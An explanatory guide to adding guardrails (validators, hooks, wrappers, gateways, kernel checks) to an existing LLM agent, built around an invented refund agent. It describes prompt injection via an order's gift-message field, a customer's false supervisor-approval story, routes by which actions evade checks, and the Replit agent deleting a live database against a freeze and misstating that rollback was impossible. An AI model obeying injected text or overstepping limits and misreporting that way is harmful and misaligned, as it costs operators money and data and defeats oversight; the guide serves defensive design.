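# Adding guardrails step by step to an existing prompt-based LLM agent

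## How a prompt-based agent works and why its written rules can fail

An LLM agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model reads a prompt, requests an action such as a database lookup or a payment, reads the result, and repeats this until the task ends. Companies use such agents to write software, answer customers and handle money. Many of these agents are restricted only by sentences in their prompt, such as "never delete production data" or "refund only within 30 days", which may not be enough. A guardrail is any check or limit outside the model's judgement that can stop or change what the agent does. A team whose agent already works can add guardrails one at a time, without rebuilding it.

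### The agent loop

A language model on its own turns text into more text. It cannot open a database or charge a card. The ordinary code around the model does that, and engineers call this code the harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, takes apart the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic and GitHub describe nearly the same design for theirs. Stripped down, it fits in six lines:

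```
1  prompt = system_prompt + tool_list + user_message
2  repeat:
3      output = model(prompt)
4      if output has no tool call: return output
5      result = run(output.tool_call)
6      prompt = prompt + output + result
```

Line 1 assembles the prompt. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, and the tool list gives the name, description and arguments of every function the model may request. In Codex, the prompt is a list of items, each with a role that, according to Bolin, indicates how much weight its content should have. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant.

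On line 3 the model writes either a closing message or one or more tool calls. A tool call is a text request for the harness to run a named function with given arguments. Nothing happens outside the model until line 5, where the harness runs the function with whatever passwords and permissions the operator gave it. Line 6 then appends the request and its result to the prompt, and the next pass begins. The model gets the full history, including the system prompt, on every call, as GitHub's *The agent loop* notes of its Copilot agent.

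Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives a sample session in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file. The model first requests that the harness run the tests, and three fail. It then requests to read two files. On the third pass, it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which succeed. The fourth output contains only text, so the loop ends. Anthropic calls each pass a turn, whereas Bolin uses "turn" for everything between one user message and the agent's reply to it. A harder task can chain dozens of tool calls, and the user may see nothing until the closing message.

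### A refund agent

Take an invented example, a shop's refund agent, with invented figures throughout. It has five tools: it can look up an order, verify the customer, issue a refund, send an email and close a ticket. Its system prompt contains these rules:

- verify identity first;
- refund only within 30 days of delivery;
- never refund more than the customer paid;
- refund once;
- ask a supervisor above $200;
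- be polite.

A customer writes that an $80 kettle arrived cracked. The model outputs a tool call to verify her identity, and the harness returns a match. The model then looks up the order, which shows that she paid $80, the kettle arrived 12 days ago, and she has had no earlier refund. It then requests an $80 refund, and the payment service returns a reference number. Its next two calls email the customer and close the ticket. The sixth output contains no tool call, only a sentence such as "Refunded $80 for the cracked kettle, customer informed." The shop's code searches that sentence for an outcome and an amount, and updates the order to match.

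The shop has 1,000 recorded runs of this refund agent. The full record of one run, with its prompts, outputs, tool calls and results, is called a trace. Checking whether the agent kept its rules requires the trace, because the closing sentence about the kettle would read the same if the agent had never verified the customer. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers record agent runs, makes the general point that even a correct final answer doesn't show whether the tool calls behind it were justified.

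### A rule in the prompt and a rule in the code

All six rules enter the loop on line 1, and the money goes out on line 5. The model's output comes between these two steps, and it depends on the rules in the same way as on everything else in the prompt, such as the tool descriptions, the customer's complaint and the results so far. A written rule makes the right output more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

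Suppose the kettle arrived 41 days ago. The model may work out the interval, apply the 30-day rule and decline. Or it may write a call for an $80 refund, which the harness then pays because line 5 doesn't include the 30-day rule.

Now suppose the shop adds a date check before line 5. The code fetches the delivery date from the shop's database, and if more than 30 days have passed, it returns a refusal instead of calling the payment service. The model can still write the wrong call, but no refund goes out through that tool. Anthropic explains that when the harness denies a call, the model gets the rejection as its tool result and typically tries something else or reports that it could not proceed.

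Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code, its coding agent. Developers write their rules for Claude Code in a file called CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of a session. Anthropic warns in the product's documentation that such files are "context, not enforced configuration". Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) states more bluntly that, for something that absolutely must not happen, "an instruction is the wrong tool". The company recommends permission settings or a hook instead. A hook is a handler that the harness triggers at a fixed point, such as before a tool call, and it can block the call. Although Anthropic is recommending its own features, its advice is more credible because the company also admits that its own model follows a written prohibition most of the time, but not always.

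Codex shows how easily the two kinds of rule can be confused. Its harness adds a message to the prompt describing a sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands. The sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex. Tools that a user connects run outside it and, Bolin writes, must enforce their own guardrails. So the prompt contains the same description of limits whichever tool the model calls, but Codex doesn't enforce those limits on tools the user connects.

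If the model follows a rule most of the time, the number of breaches depends on how many runs the rule applies to. If it applies to all 1,000 of the shop's runs and the model follows it in 99% of them (an invented rate), the shop should expect ten breaches. That is tolerable for a rule about politeness, but probably not for one against refunding people the agent hasn't identified, where a few large refunds could cost more than all the others combined.

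The agent still needs its prompt. A check can block a bad refund, but it can't pick the right order, explain the policy to an annoyed customer or recognize that she wanted an exchange. An agent with good checks and no written rules would keep proposing refunds that the harness blocks. Rules like "be polite" also have to stay in the prompt because they can't be reduced to a comparison that code could run.

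### Three causes of a broken rule

The simplest cause is that the model makes a mistake, without anyone working against the agent. It may miscount the days since delivery. The rule may also be unclear. For example, "refund once" could mean once per order or, when two items arrive broken, once per item. Sometimes the information the model receives is misleading. Suppose the payment service sends the $80 but its reply gets lost, and the harness appends a timeout message to the prompt. The timeout message makes it reasonable to conclude that the refund failed, as a careful human clerk might, so the model requests a second one.

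Anthropic says its model can fail to follow a prompted rule under pressure, in long sessions and in ambiguous situations, among other conditions. Long sessions can also remove a rule from the prompt, after which it has no influence on the model. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so harnesses shorten the history when it grows too long. According to Bolin, an early version of Codex replaced the conversation with a summary, and an instruction that the user had typed halfway through could survive only if the summary included it. Claude Code reloads its main rule file after shortening the history, but rule files that belong to a subfolder stay out of the prompt until the agent accesses that folder again.

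Developers usually respond to a mistake by adding another sentence to the prompt. According to Anthropic, however, each extra line makes the model follow the important instructions less strictly, particularly if some of the instructions contradict each other.

A different failure occurs when a user persuades the agent to make an exception. Suppose a customer asks for a $340 refund and writes that a supervisor approved it by phone this morning. That claim is now in the same prompt as the rule about supervisors. The system role ranks above the user role, but this only gives the rule more weight, so a plausible story can still outweigh a terse rule. The customer may be telling the truth, but the agent has no tool to check.

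The third cause is prompt injection, where the model follows text in the data the agent reads as if it were an instruction. Anthropic's example is a file that the agent opens as part of its task. For the refund agent, the text could be in an order's gift-message field, where someone has typed that this customer has already passed verification and should receive the full amount. The model receives this text on line 6, in the result of a legitimate order lookup. A stranger might have written it, or the customer in the chat. Injection differs from persuasion because the words arrive as data from a tool rather than in the user's messages.

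Changes to the prompt affect these causes differently. Clearer wording or a better model should reduce honest mistakes, and the shop can estimate how many remain from its ordinary traces. Persuasion and injection involve someone who can try again with different wording, so a low breach rate among 1,000 ordinary customers is weak evidence of how often the agent will break its rules once a working trick spreads.

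A check before line 5 can catch an error whatever its cause. A $120 refund on an $80 kettle is too large whether the model made a mistake, accepted a false story or followed instructions in a gift message. But the check must take its facts from a source the model cannot write to. If the refund tool accepts the argument "supervisor approved: yes" and the check relies on it, a customer who persuades the model to supply that argument also gets past the check.

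### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the coding agent of Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing it. The agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that it did so during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes to production systems, and despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

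Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database and wrote that this "should never be possible". Why the agent did so is much less certain. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent apologized and said it had panicked after some queries came back empty. This widely quoted confession is model output, written afterwards and on request, so it should not count as a record of what caused the deletion. The agent was wrong about something easier to check when it told Lemkin that a rollback would not work in this case, and he then recovered the data himself.

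Fortune doesn't mention any injected text or anyone persuading the agent to ignore its instructions, so the failure seems to have been the model's own mistake. Whatever the cause, the freeze did not remove the agent's access to the live database, so the system ran the command when the model produced it.

Replit's fixes support this point. Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode that lets users work with the agent without risking live code. None of these is a more strongly worded instruction. With the databases separated, if the same model made the same mistake during development, it would destroy only the development data.

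### Adding checks to an agent that already runs

The shop can do for its refund agent, on a smaller scale, what Replit did for its platform, and three kinds of guardrail cover most of what it needs. A validator checks a proposed action before it runs, just ahead of line 5, and allows it, refuses it or sends it for review. An output schema is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and values that a model's output may have. With a schema, the agent's closing message on line 4 gives the shop's code a labelled outcome and amount, which the code now has to find by searching a sentence. A state machine is a fixed set of states and the permitted moves between them, held in code rather than in the prompt. It tracks a case's progress from one pass to the next and can block a refund before verification.

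Retrofitting these layers means adding them to the existing agent while keeping the model, the prompt, the five tools and most of the code. The shop could instead rewrite the refund process as a conventional program that calls a model only for small jobs, such as reading the complaint. That might well produce a tidier system, but the shop would have to replace something that mostly works, and it would struggle to tell which part of the new design had helped. With a retrofit, the shop can put one check in front of the refund tool, leave the other four tools alone, and compare the new traces with the 1,000 it already has.

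## Listing the agent's actions and rules, and choosing what to guard first

Adding guardrails to a working agent takes seven steps. The team first lists what the agent can do and which rules it should follow, because it can't guard an action it doesn't know about. It then decides where in the system a check can stop each action. Next, it writes checks for the actions that change something outside the agent, gives the agent's output a fixed format, and moves the order of steps from the prompt into code. Each check first runs on live traffic without blocking anything, and the team turns on blocking once the results look right. Finally, the team measures what each check adds.

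### What the agent can do

The harness already contains the list of tools the model may request. For each tool, the team should note whether it only reads, makes a change the shop can reverse, or makes one it can't. It should also note whose credentials the harness uses to run the tool, and the worst single call those credentials allow. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes a fuller record for each tool, with a risk level, a permission scope and the fields that identify a repeated request, but a spreadsheet will do for five tools. The refund agent's might look like this, with invented details:

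| Action | Class | Credentials | Worst single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Read-only | Shop-wide database account | Returns another customer's address and purchases |
| Verify the customer | Read-only | Shop-wide database account | Confirms an impostor |
| Issue a refund | Irreversible write | Shop's payment account | Pays out $5,000, the account's limit |
| Send an email | Irreversible write | Shop's mail account | Sends customer data to a stranger |
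| Close a ticket | Reversible write | Helpdesk account | Hides an unresolved complaint |
| Update the order after the run | Reversible write | Database account with write access | Marks an unpaid refund as paid |

The order update is easy to miss because the shop's own code makes it, without a tool call from the agent. Agents that can run shell commands can also take actions that aren't on the tool list.

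The agent's credentials largely determine how much harm a call can do. With a shop-wide database account, the agent can open any customer's order. If the lookup instead used the login of the customer in the chat, it could at worst return another of her own orders.

It can be harder to tell whether a write is reversible. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for exact restoration. The system must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent's own account must be able to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A card refund fails the last two, because the customer has the money and the shop needs her cooperation to get it back. On their five-class scale, a refund fits "hard to recover", one step short of irreversible. With only three classes, the shop should count it as irreversible, since the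 harness can't undo it alone.

An undo function isn't enough either. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a text file, they got the original text back but erased any edit someone else had made since the save. This happened in all eight cases with such an edit. In the shop, restoring yesterday's order record could erase a return that the warehouse logged this morning.

The class can also depend on the arguments. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) assigns risk to the call rather than the tool's name, because a filtered delete and an unfiltered one use the same tool. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) likewise grades a calendar event as more severe if the invitation goes to an outsider. When a tool has several effects at once, *L3M* (2026) gives it the class of the effect that is hardest to undo. For example, if closing a ticket also emails the customer a survey, the shop can reopen the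 ticket but not recall the email. The safe default is to class each tool by its worst call and use a lower class only for narrow forms of the call that code can recognize.

Read-only tools need less attention, but they still need some. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) sorts the 69 tools of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, into 44 local reads, 24 writes or outward actions, and one tool that fetches web pages. The web tool is classed separately because the URL it requests can carry data out. Local reads skip the audit on the grounds that a read does no harm until the agent writes or sends something. But the refund agent sends something every time it replies in chat. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) count messages to the user as a third kind of action, alongside reads and writes. That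 seems right here, since the reply could include another customer's address.

These labels may not be obvious to the shop. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. When one of them reviewed 148 of the labels with AI suggestions, he agreed with only 75 and rated 67 higher. Suppliers' own labels are no more reliable. Ten tools that the draft classed as irreversible came with a hint that they were read-only. The draft may be wrong about some of them, but mistaking a dangerous tool for a safe one can do much more harm than the reverse, which only takes the shop a little extra time.

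### Which rules can move into code

Next, the team goes through the prompt sentence by sentence and asks which rules code could enforce. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *StateGate*, propose four questions for this. StateGate is a method for shortening long prompts by moving rules into a program that checks evidence between the stages of a task. A rule moves only if the answer to every question is yes:

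- Can code decide mechanically whether the agent followed the rule? Matters of taste fail here.
- Does following it leave lasting evidence? Reasoning inside the model leaves none.
- Does it matter across a stage boundary? A one-off requirement within a stage stays in the prompt.
- Could the team delete the sentence without losing anything? A sentence that also supplies background has to stay.

Here is how the refund agent's six rules fare:

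| Rule | Code can decide | Lasting evidence | Crosses a stage boundary | Safe to delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify identity first | Yes | Yes, the verification record | Yes | No, it tells the model where to start |
| Refund only within 30 days | Yes | Yes, the delivery date | No | No, the model has to explain it to customers |
| Never refund more than the customer paid | Yes | Yes, the payment record | No | Probably |
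| Refund once | Not yet | Yes, the payment record | Yes | Only once the shop defines it |
| Ask a supervisor above $200 | Yes | No record of approvals | Yes | No, the model has to know when to ask |
| Be polite | No | No | No | No |

Read strictly, the questions leave all six rules in the prompt, which is a poor result for an agent that pays out money. This happens because StateGate aims to shorten the prompt, so its questions test whether a sentence is safe to delete. A team adding guardrails can put the rule in code and keep the sentence too.

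The stage-boundary question does more harm because it leaves out the 30-day limit and the limit on the amount. Both apply at a single moment, the refund call, but breaking either costs the shop money. For a retrofit, it is better to ask whether breaking the rule changes something outside the agent. Treating every refund call as a stage boundary would have the same effect. With these two changes, the rules on identity, the 30 days and the amount can go into code straight away.

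Two other rules need work first. "Refund once" could mean once per order or once per item. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that turns users' corrections into rules for coding agents and leaves a rule inactive while its meaning is ambiguous. The shop wrote the refund rule, so it can decide which meaning to use. The supervisor rule lacks evidence that code can check, so the shop would have to start recording approvals somewhere the model can't write. Until then, code can refuse everything above $200.

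A rule like "be polite" stays in the prompt. *interwhen* (2026) describes a similar guideline, "prioritize customer satisfaction", as too informal to check reliably. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark of whether coding agents follow a software project's rules, similarly has checks for all 823 mandatory rules in its scope but, by design, none for the 166 that only say "should".

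### Whether coded rules always hold

Huang and colleagues claim to prove that compliance with coded rules is "identically one", however long the prompt grows, while compliance with written rules decays, but they assume the first result rather than prove it. Their formal model has *m* required steps. If a rule is only text, the LLM has some probability of acting on it at each step, and overall compliance is the product of those probabilities. If the rule is in code, compliance is (1 − δ)^*m*, where δ is the probability that a single judgement by the code fails. This equals 1 only if δ is 0. With six steps and a δ of 1%, it is about 94%.

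Their definition of compliance also makes the claim weaker than it sounds. A run complies if the code marks every required step complete, so if a check is looser than its rule, a run can count as compliant even though the agent broke the rule. Even perfect checks wouldn't make every run comply, because StateGate stops a run that keeps failing. A correct check can only guarantee that no run gets past it without meeting its condition.

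The experiment gives the claim little support. It consists of one security audit, in which the agent had to find a hidden way around a program's login. Huang and colleagues compared four set-ups:

| Set-up | Minutes | Source files recovered | Files analysed | Flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long prompt | 34.7 | 6 | 6 | No |
| Workflow graph | 55.1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Workflow graph with checks between stages | 79.8 | 25,232 | 19 | No |
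| StateGate | 66.5 | 178 | 178 | Yes |

The third set-up had checks between stages but relied on the agent's own report of what it had done within each stage, and the agent looked at 19 of 25,232 files. This fits the idea that a check should use evidence rather than the agent's own account. But that agent also faced about 140 times as many files as the one under StateGate, so the shares of files the two agents analysed are hardly comparable. The preprint doesn't state which model ran or how often, and it leaves the test of StateGate's separate compression strategies to a later version. The comparison also covers only one task with one flaw, so it can't establish a general rate of compliance.

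Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) provide a much better test in *NOMOS*. In their system, a language model translates a written policy into rules, which ordinary code then applies before each tool call. They ran an agent on τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated airline and retail customers, and scored its writes against a separate, hand-written set of rules. With the coded rules on, violations fell from 66.3% of writes (234 of 353) to 2.6% (3 of 116) for the airline, and from 30.8% (188 of 611) to 6.9% (40 of 582) for the retailer.

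These reductions are large, but 40 retail violations remained. Of these, 21 fell under two clauses that NOMOS had never turned into rules, one on where a refund goes and one on exchanging an item for itself. Another 14 fell under the clause on customer confirmation, mostly because NOMOS had not attached that rule to the tool that changes a customer's address. The last five fell under a clause about looking up the order first, which NOMOS had also left out. Only one call got past a live check that should have refused it. Coded rules therefore seem very reliable on the calls they cover, and the failures come from what the code leaves out. The true violation rate may be somewhat higher, since nobody measured violations of clauses missing from both sets of rules.

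A coded rule can also allow more than the written rule it implements. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports that 98 of 715 permissions (13.7%) gave more access than the written policy, because the software enforcing them couldn't check conditions. The shop would make a similar mistake if it applied the $200 threshold to each call separately, because the agent could then pay out $340 as two refunds of $170 without asking anyone.

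A rule can also be too strict. In NOMOS, the sentence "authenticate the user before any action" first became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two lookups that perform authentication. Yu and colleagues caught that rule before it ran, but another reached the live agent and blocked some cabin upgrades that the airline's policy allows.

Writing the code for the rules is now cheap. In *ActPlane* (2026), a coding agent translated 607 written policies into rules for about $0.03 each, though a translation only had to compile to count as a success. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends checking that each relevant written requirement has at least one coded rule. That check would probably have found the two clauses behind 21 of the retail violations. It would not have found the gap in the confirmation rule, which existed but didn't cover every tool it should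 have.

### Reading the traces for a baseline

The shop can now check its 1,000 traces to see which of the possible problems actually occur. It needs to include runs that ended well, because these can also contain violations. In Yu and colleagues' retail test without coded rules, 52 of the 239 runs that passed the benchmark contained a violation. On τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, Cao and colleagues reported violations in 27–78% of successful runs, depending on the model and the type of task. Their figure is higher partly because it includes misleading statements to the customer. GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own.

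The best starting point is the payment service's records, not what the agent wrote. For each refund, a short script can compare the amount, the delivery date, any earlier refunds and the time of verification with the shop's database. A second script can compare the updated order with the payment to find cases where the shop's code misread the closing sentence. A person then has to read the conversations to find refunds that broke no rule but weren't what the customer asked for.

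A language model could do some of this reading. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's prompt and has a model check traces against them. In one airline trace with a perfect benchmark score, AgentPex flagged the agent for not confirming that two cancellations had gone through. Confirming them is sensible, but that step came from a plan AgentPex had predicted, not from an explicit rule in the prompt, so a shop should count such findings separately.

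Facts are better checked by code than by a model. When Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 159 writes, it disagreed with their coded checker on 77. In 30 of those cases, the model was wrong about a fact that could be determined from the transcript, such as whether a flight had already departed.

Most of the other disagreements were about what a rule meant. If one "yes" from the customer can cover several announced changes, the retail violation rate without coded rules drops from 30.8% to 13.6%. The shop should therefore settle what "refund once" means before it counts violations. It should also leave out runs where a rule never applied, since a run without a refund can't show whether the agent follows the 30-day limit.

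Suppose 50 of the shop's 1,000 runs ended in a wrong side effect (all figures here are invented), and the shop sorts each of those runs into only one class. In 20 runs, the agent issued a refund that broke a rule on amount or eligibility. In 12, the agent issued a refund before verification or repeated one. In 8, the shop's code misread the agent's closing sentence and updated the order wrongly. In 10, the agent did something the rules permit but the customer didn't want, such as refunding an item she had hoped to exchange. The 50 exclude runs in which the agent wrongly turned a customer away, because those runs changed nothing outside the agent.

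### Ranking by loss

The shop then estimates what an average case in each class costs, including staff time, and multiplies by the count:

| Class (invented figures) | Runs | Cost per run | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks an amount or eligibility rule | 20 | $60 | $1,200 |
| Before verification, or repeated | 12 | $80 | $960 |
| Permitted, but not what the customer wanted | 10 | $40 | $400 |
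| Misread free-text outcome | 8 | $15 | $120 |
| All | 50 | | $2,680 |

The top two classes account for 81% of the loss, and both go through the refund tool, so that tool gets the first check. The order of those two classes is less certain because they are only $240 apart, and with counts this small, another 1,000 runs could easily reverse them. Misread outcomes cost the least, but adding a fixed output format takes fairly little effort, so it needn't wait until last. No single kind of guardrail catches all four classes.

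The shop could avoid ranking by having a person approve every write. Waghmare and Sufi tested a similar simple policy by replaying 1,209 ordinary benchmark runs, and it would have paused them 1,895 times, or about 1.6 times per run. At that rate, having the agent issue refunds would save the staff little work.

Ranking by loss can miss rare irreversible actions, because the traces may not contain any. Suppose the agent never emailed one customer's details to a stranger in the 1,000 runs. If the runs are independent, the upper limit on the true rate, at 95% confidence, is still about 3 in 1,000. If each leak cost $20,000 (also an invented figure), three would cost $60,000, more than 20 times the total in the table, yet the ranking would put this loss at zero. That limit also assumes that future customers will behave like past ones, which an attacker won't. A similar ranking done at Replit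 the day before its agent deleted the production database might well have missed that risk too.

These actions need a separate rule based on the worst calls in the inventory. If the worst single call of an irreversible action would do more harm than the shop could accept even once, the shop should guard that action from the start, however rarely it appears in the traces. Waghmare and Sufi suggest a stricter policy, under which an agent never takes an irreversible action on its own. A person would then have to approve every email the refund agent sends. Often the shop can reduce the harm the worst call could do instead. The email tool can take the recipient's address from the customer's record rather than from the model, and a limit of $200 per payment on the agent's account would cut the worst single refund from $5,000 to $200.

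## Deciding where a check must sit to see the action

The shop has chosen the refund tool for its first check, and most of the rules are ready to be coded. It still has to decide where that code should run. A check's enforcement point is the place where it runs and can stop an action. The check can only refuse actions that pass through that point, so it can't stop a refund that goes out by another route, however good its rules are.

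A team that can't rewrite its agent can put the check in five places: a wrapper around the tool's function, a hook in the harness, a gateway in front of the servers that provide tools, the credentials and limits of the target system (such as the shop's payment account), or the operating system that everything runs on.

### A wrapper around the tool

A wrapper is a function that takes the same arguments as the tool and runs the check first:

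```
1  function checked_refund(order, amount):
2      if the rules forbid it: return "Refused: " + reason
3      return issue_refund(order, amount)
```

The shop connects the refund tool to `checked_refund` instead of `issue_refund`. Nothing else in the agent changes. The wrapper gets the exact order number and amount, and it can look up anything else in the shop's database. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes adding wrappers to an existing harness in four steps, starting with tool calls. The paper's wrapper for actions took a median of 22 microseconds, which is negligible next to a model call that takes seconds.

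A wrapper checks only the tool it wraps, and some tools can't be wrapped. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for its agent toolkit, describes checks that run before and after any function tool a developer writes. These checks don't apply to OpenAI's hosted tools or to its built-in tools for using a computer, running shell commands and editing files, which can do a lot of damage.

### Microsoft's ten-line retrofit

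In April, Microsoft (2026) announced its Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source library that checks agents' actions against written policies. Microsoft's *Guide* to retrofitting an existing agent promises a policy check and an audit trail for about ten new lines of code. The lines wrap the whole agent rather than a tool:

```
1  if message matches a blocked pattern: refuse
2  otherwise: run_agent(message)
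```

The patterns are strings such as "DROP TABLE", a command that deletes a database table. In the demonstration, the check blocks a message containing that command and lets through a request to summarize a sales report. The agent's code doesn't change.

The check runs once, on the user's message, before the loop starts, and the new lines don't pass it the agent's tool calls. The sample policy allows anything that matches no rule, so a customer's complaint about a cracked kettle gets through, and the agent could then issue a $5,000 refund unchecked. The check would also miss a prompt injection in an order's gift message, because that text arrives later, in a tool result.

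The tutorial's wrapper needs little code, but it is in the wrong place to control side effects. The shop could call the same library from line 2 of `checked_refund`, with the order and amount as input. OpenAI similarly recommends, for its own toolkit, validating next to the tool that causes the side effect. By default, its checks on user input run at the same time as the agent, so a tool may already have run when a check fails.

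Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes other gaps. If a developer installs the toolkit without loading any policies, it allows every action, but the dashboard can still label the agent "governed". The toolkit also checks each action separately, so an agent that is allowed to read the customer list and post to a chat channel can post the list there.

### A hook in the harness

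A hook runs just before line 5 of the agent loop. According to Anthropic, Claude Code triggers its hooks on every tool call, with one named exception, and gives the hook a structured description of the call. In Anthropic's example, the agent requests a shell command that deletes a folder. A short script finds the forbidden command and returns "deny", and the harness blocks the call. The team writes one function and registers it, without changing the tools. If the shop wrote its own harness, it can add a function call before line 5 for the same effect.

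A single hook also covers tools added later, whereas each tool needs its own wrapper. The hook can use the run's history too, for example to check whether the agent verified the customer before requesting a refund. A wrapper, however, also checks calls to the same function from other programs in the shop.

Hooks and wrappers can't control what a tool does once it starts. If a coding agent writes a script that deletes files and then asks to run it, the hook receives only the command to run the script. *ActPlane* tested this with three violations of each of 38 rules: one committed directly by the agent, one through a script, and one with the forbidden step hidden in a harmless-looking file. Three systems that check tool calls detected 34–40% of the 114 violations. ActPlane's system, which runs in the kernel (the core of the operating system), detected 77.2%.

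The size of that gap depends on the test's design. Two-thirds of the violations were indirect, so a check that caught every direct violation and nothing else would have scored 33%. The systems performed about equally well on direct violations. The refund agent has no shell and can't write scripts, so the gap matters much less for it than for a coding agent.

### A gateway in front of tool servers

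Some agents get their tools from separate servers, often through the Model Context Protocol. A gateway is a program between the harness and those servers that forwards only the requests its policy allows. Microsoft's toolkit can also run as a gateway, where it checks every call, scans the tools' descriptions for hidden instructions, and inspects each server's response before the agent reads it. To add a gateway, the team mostly just changes the address the harness connects to, and several agents can share one gateway.

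A gateway only gets the traffic that someone routes through it. The refund agent's tools are functions in the shop's own code, so a gateway would receive none of their calls until the shop moved them to a server, which is a lot of work for five tools.

### The credentials and limits of the target system

The shop can also set the $200 limit per payment in its payment account, which takes no new code. The limit would then apply to every request made with that account's key, whichever program sends it. But the payment company doesn't know when the kettle arrived or whether the customer passed verification, so it can't apply most of the shop's rules.

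Any program that can read the payment key can get around the other checks by contacting the payment company directly. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* therefore recommends keeping keys out of the agent's environment. The agent sends its requests without a key to a proxy, a program that runs outside that environment. The proxy can log each request and check its destination against a list of permitted ones before adding the key and forwarding the request.

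This is harder with encrypted traffic, which most web services use. The proxy can't read the request or add a key unless it decrypts the traffic. Some programs also ignore proxy settings and connect directly. Anthropic's alternative is a custom tool that sends each request to a service outside the agent's environment, and that service makes the authenticated call. This suits the refund agent, which needs the payment key for only one operation.

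### The operating system

Every file change, new process and network connection goes through the kernel, so a check there also covers scripts and the programs they start. The agent's code doesn't change, but someone has to configure the machine. Coverage depends on the product. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's shell sandbox covers only shell commands, not the agent's file tools, hooks or tool servers. The company says its separate sandbox runtime encloses the whole process.

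The kernel has little information about what an action means. It can record a connection to the payment company, but not whether the refund was for $80 or $5,000. This limited ActPlane in a test of 361 safety tasks. Without enforcement, 106 of them ended unsafely, and ActPlane stopped 78 of those. The other 28 involved harmful messages, harmful file contents, or changes inside a separate service, such as a database. ActPlane slowed workloads modestly, by 1.9–8.4%.

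An operating system often refuses an action with just an error code, which doesn't help the agent correct itself. When *ActPlane* removed the explanations from its refusals, it detected almost as many violations (75.4%), but the agent then complied in only 31.4% of the detected cases, compared with 97.7% with explanations. A refund wrapper should also return the reason for a refusal.

### What each placement covers

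A vendor's description of its product may not make clear which actions the product actually checks. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, provide a way to measure this. They list 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect, and compare eight placements:

- no check at all;
- a gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP, the standard web protocol;
- that gateway, with direct network connections blocked;
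- a gateway for all tool servers, with the same block;
- the harness's own permission system;
- the permission system plus a gateway;
- a policy engine inside the harness process;
- the kernel.

The three placements in the harness cover the same paths, so they share a column below. "Depends" means the answer varies with how the team connects the parts.

| Path | HTTP gateway | Gateway for all tool servers, direct network blocked | Harness | Kernel |
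|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that only changes the harness's memory | No | No | Yes | No |
| File or network operation by the harness process | No | No | No | Yes |
| Program started by a tool | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Direct network connection | No | Blocked | No | Yes |
| Request through a local helper program | No | No | No | Yes |
| Tool server over HTTP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool server run as a child process | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
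| Tool server over another local channel | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool that itself calls a tool server | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Work passed to another agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| Job handed to a scheduler | No | No | No | Depends |
| Background process that outlives the call | No | No | No | Yes |
| Effect of the model's text, without a tool call | No | Depends | No | Yes |
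| Tool-server request other than a tool call | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Request from a tool server to the harness | No | No | No | Yes |

The plain HTTP gateway reliably checks only one of the 15 paths. Five paths can be checked only in the kernel: operations by the harness process, local helpers, scheduled jobs, background processes, and requests from a tool server back to the harness. Toyoda and colleagues also classified existing products, and gateways were the largest group.

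The figure of five depends partly on definitions. Their example of an operation by the harness process is Claude Code's built-in file tools, which they count as escaping any check in the harness. But according to the University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code, permission rules govern those tools, so a check in the harness can refuse a request to write a file even if it doesn't observe the file operation itself.

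### Testing the placements against kernel records

The table comes from analysis, and Toyoda and colleagues then tested part of it. They ran a fixed set of 15 actions, which are not the same as the 15 paths. Seven were tool calls, and the other eight wrote files, started processes, made direct network connections or accessed credentials. A script replayed the actions through a real harness, without a model, so every run was identical. Before each run, the script sent an action that the policy had to refuse, and it continued only if the action was refused. A team could use the same step to detect when a toolkit has no policies loaded.

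A separate sensor recorded what happened in the kernel, and guardscope compared those records with the decisions each product reported, rather than relying on the products' own logs. Guardscope counted an action as checked if it crossed an enforcement point, as prevented if something outside the policy, such as a network filter, blocked it, and as bypassed if it took effect without either.

The results matched the table for the kinds of action tested. As a plain gateway, Microsoft's toolkit decided on only the HTTP tool calls. Blocking direct connections stopped both direct network actions. The harness's permission system and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions ran unchecked.

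Adding the gateway to the harness check made no difference to coverage because the harness already checks every tool call that reaches the gateway. The gateway adds detail, such as the full request and its headers, which might support a better decision about that call. But both checks sit on the route that tool calls take, so neither covers an action that never becomes a tool call.

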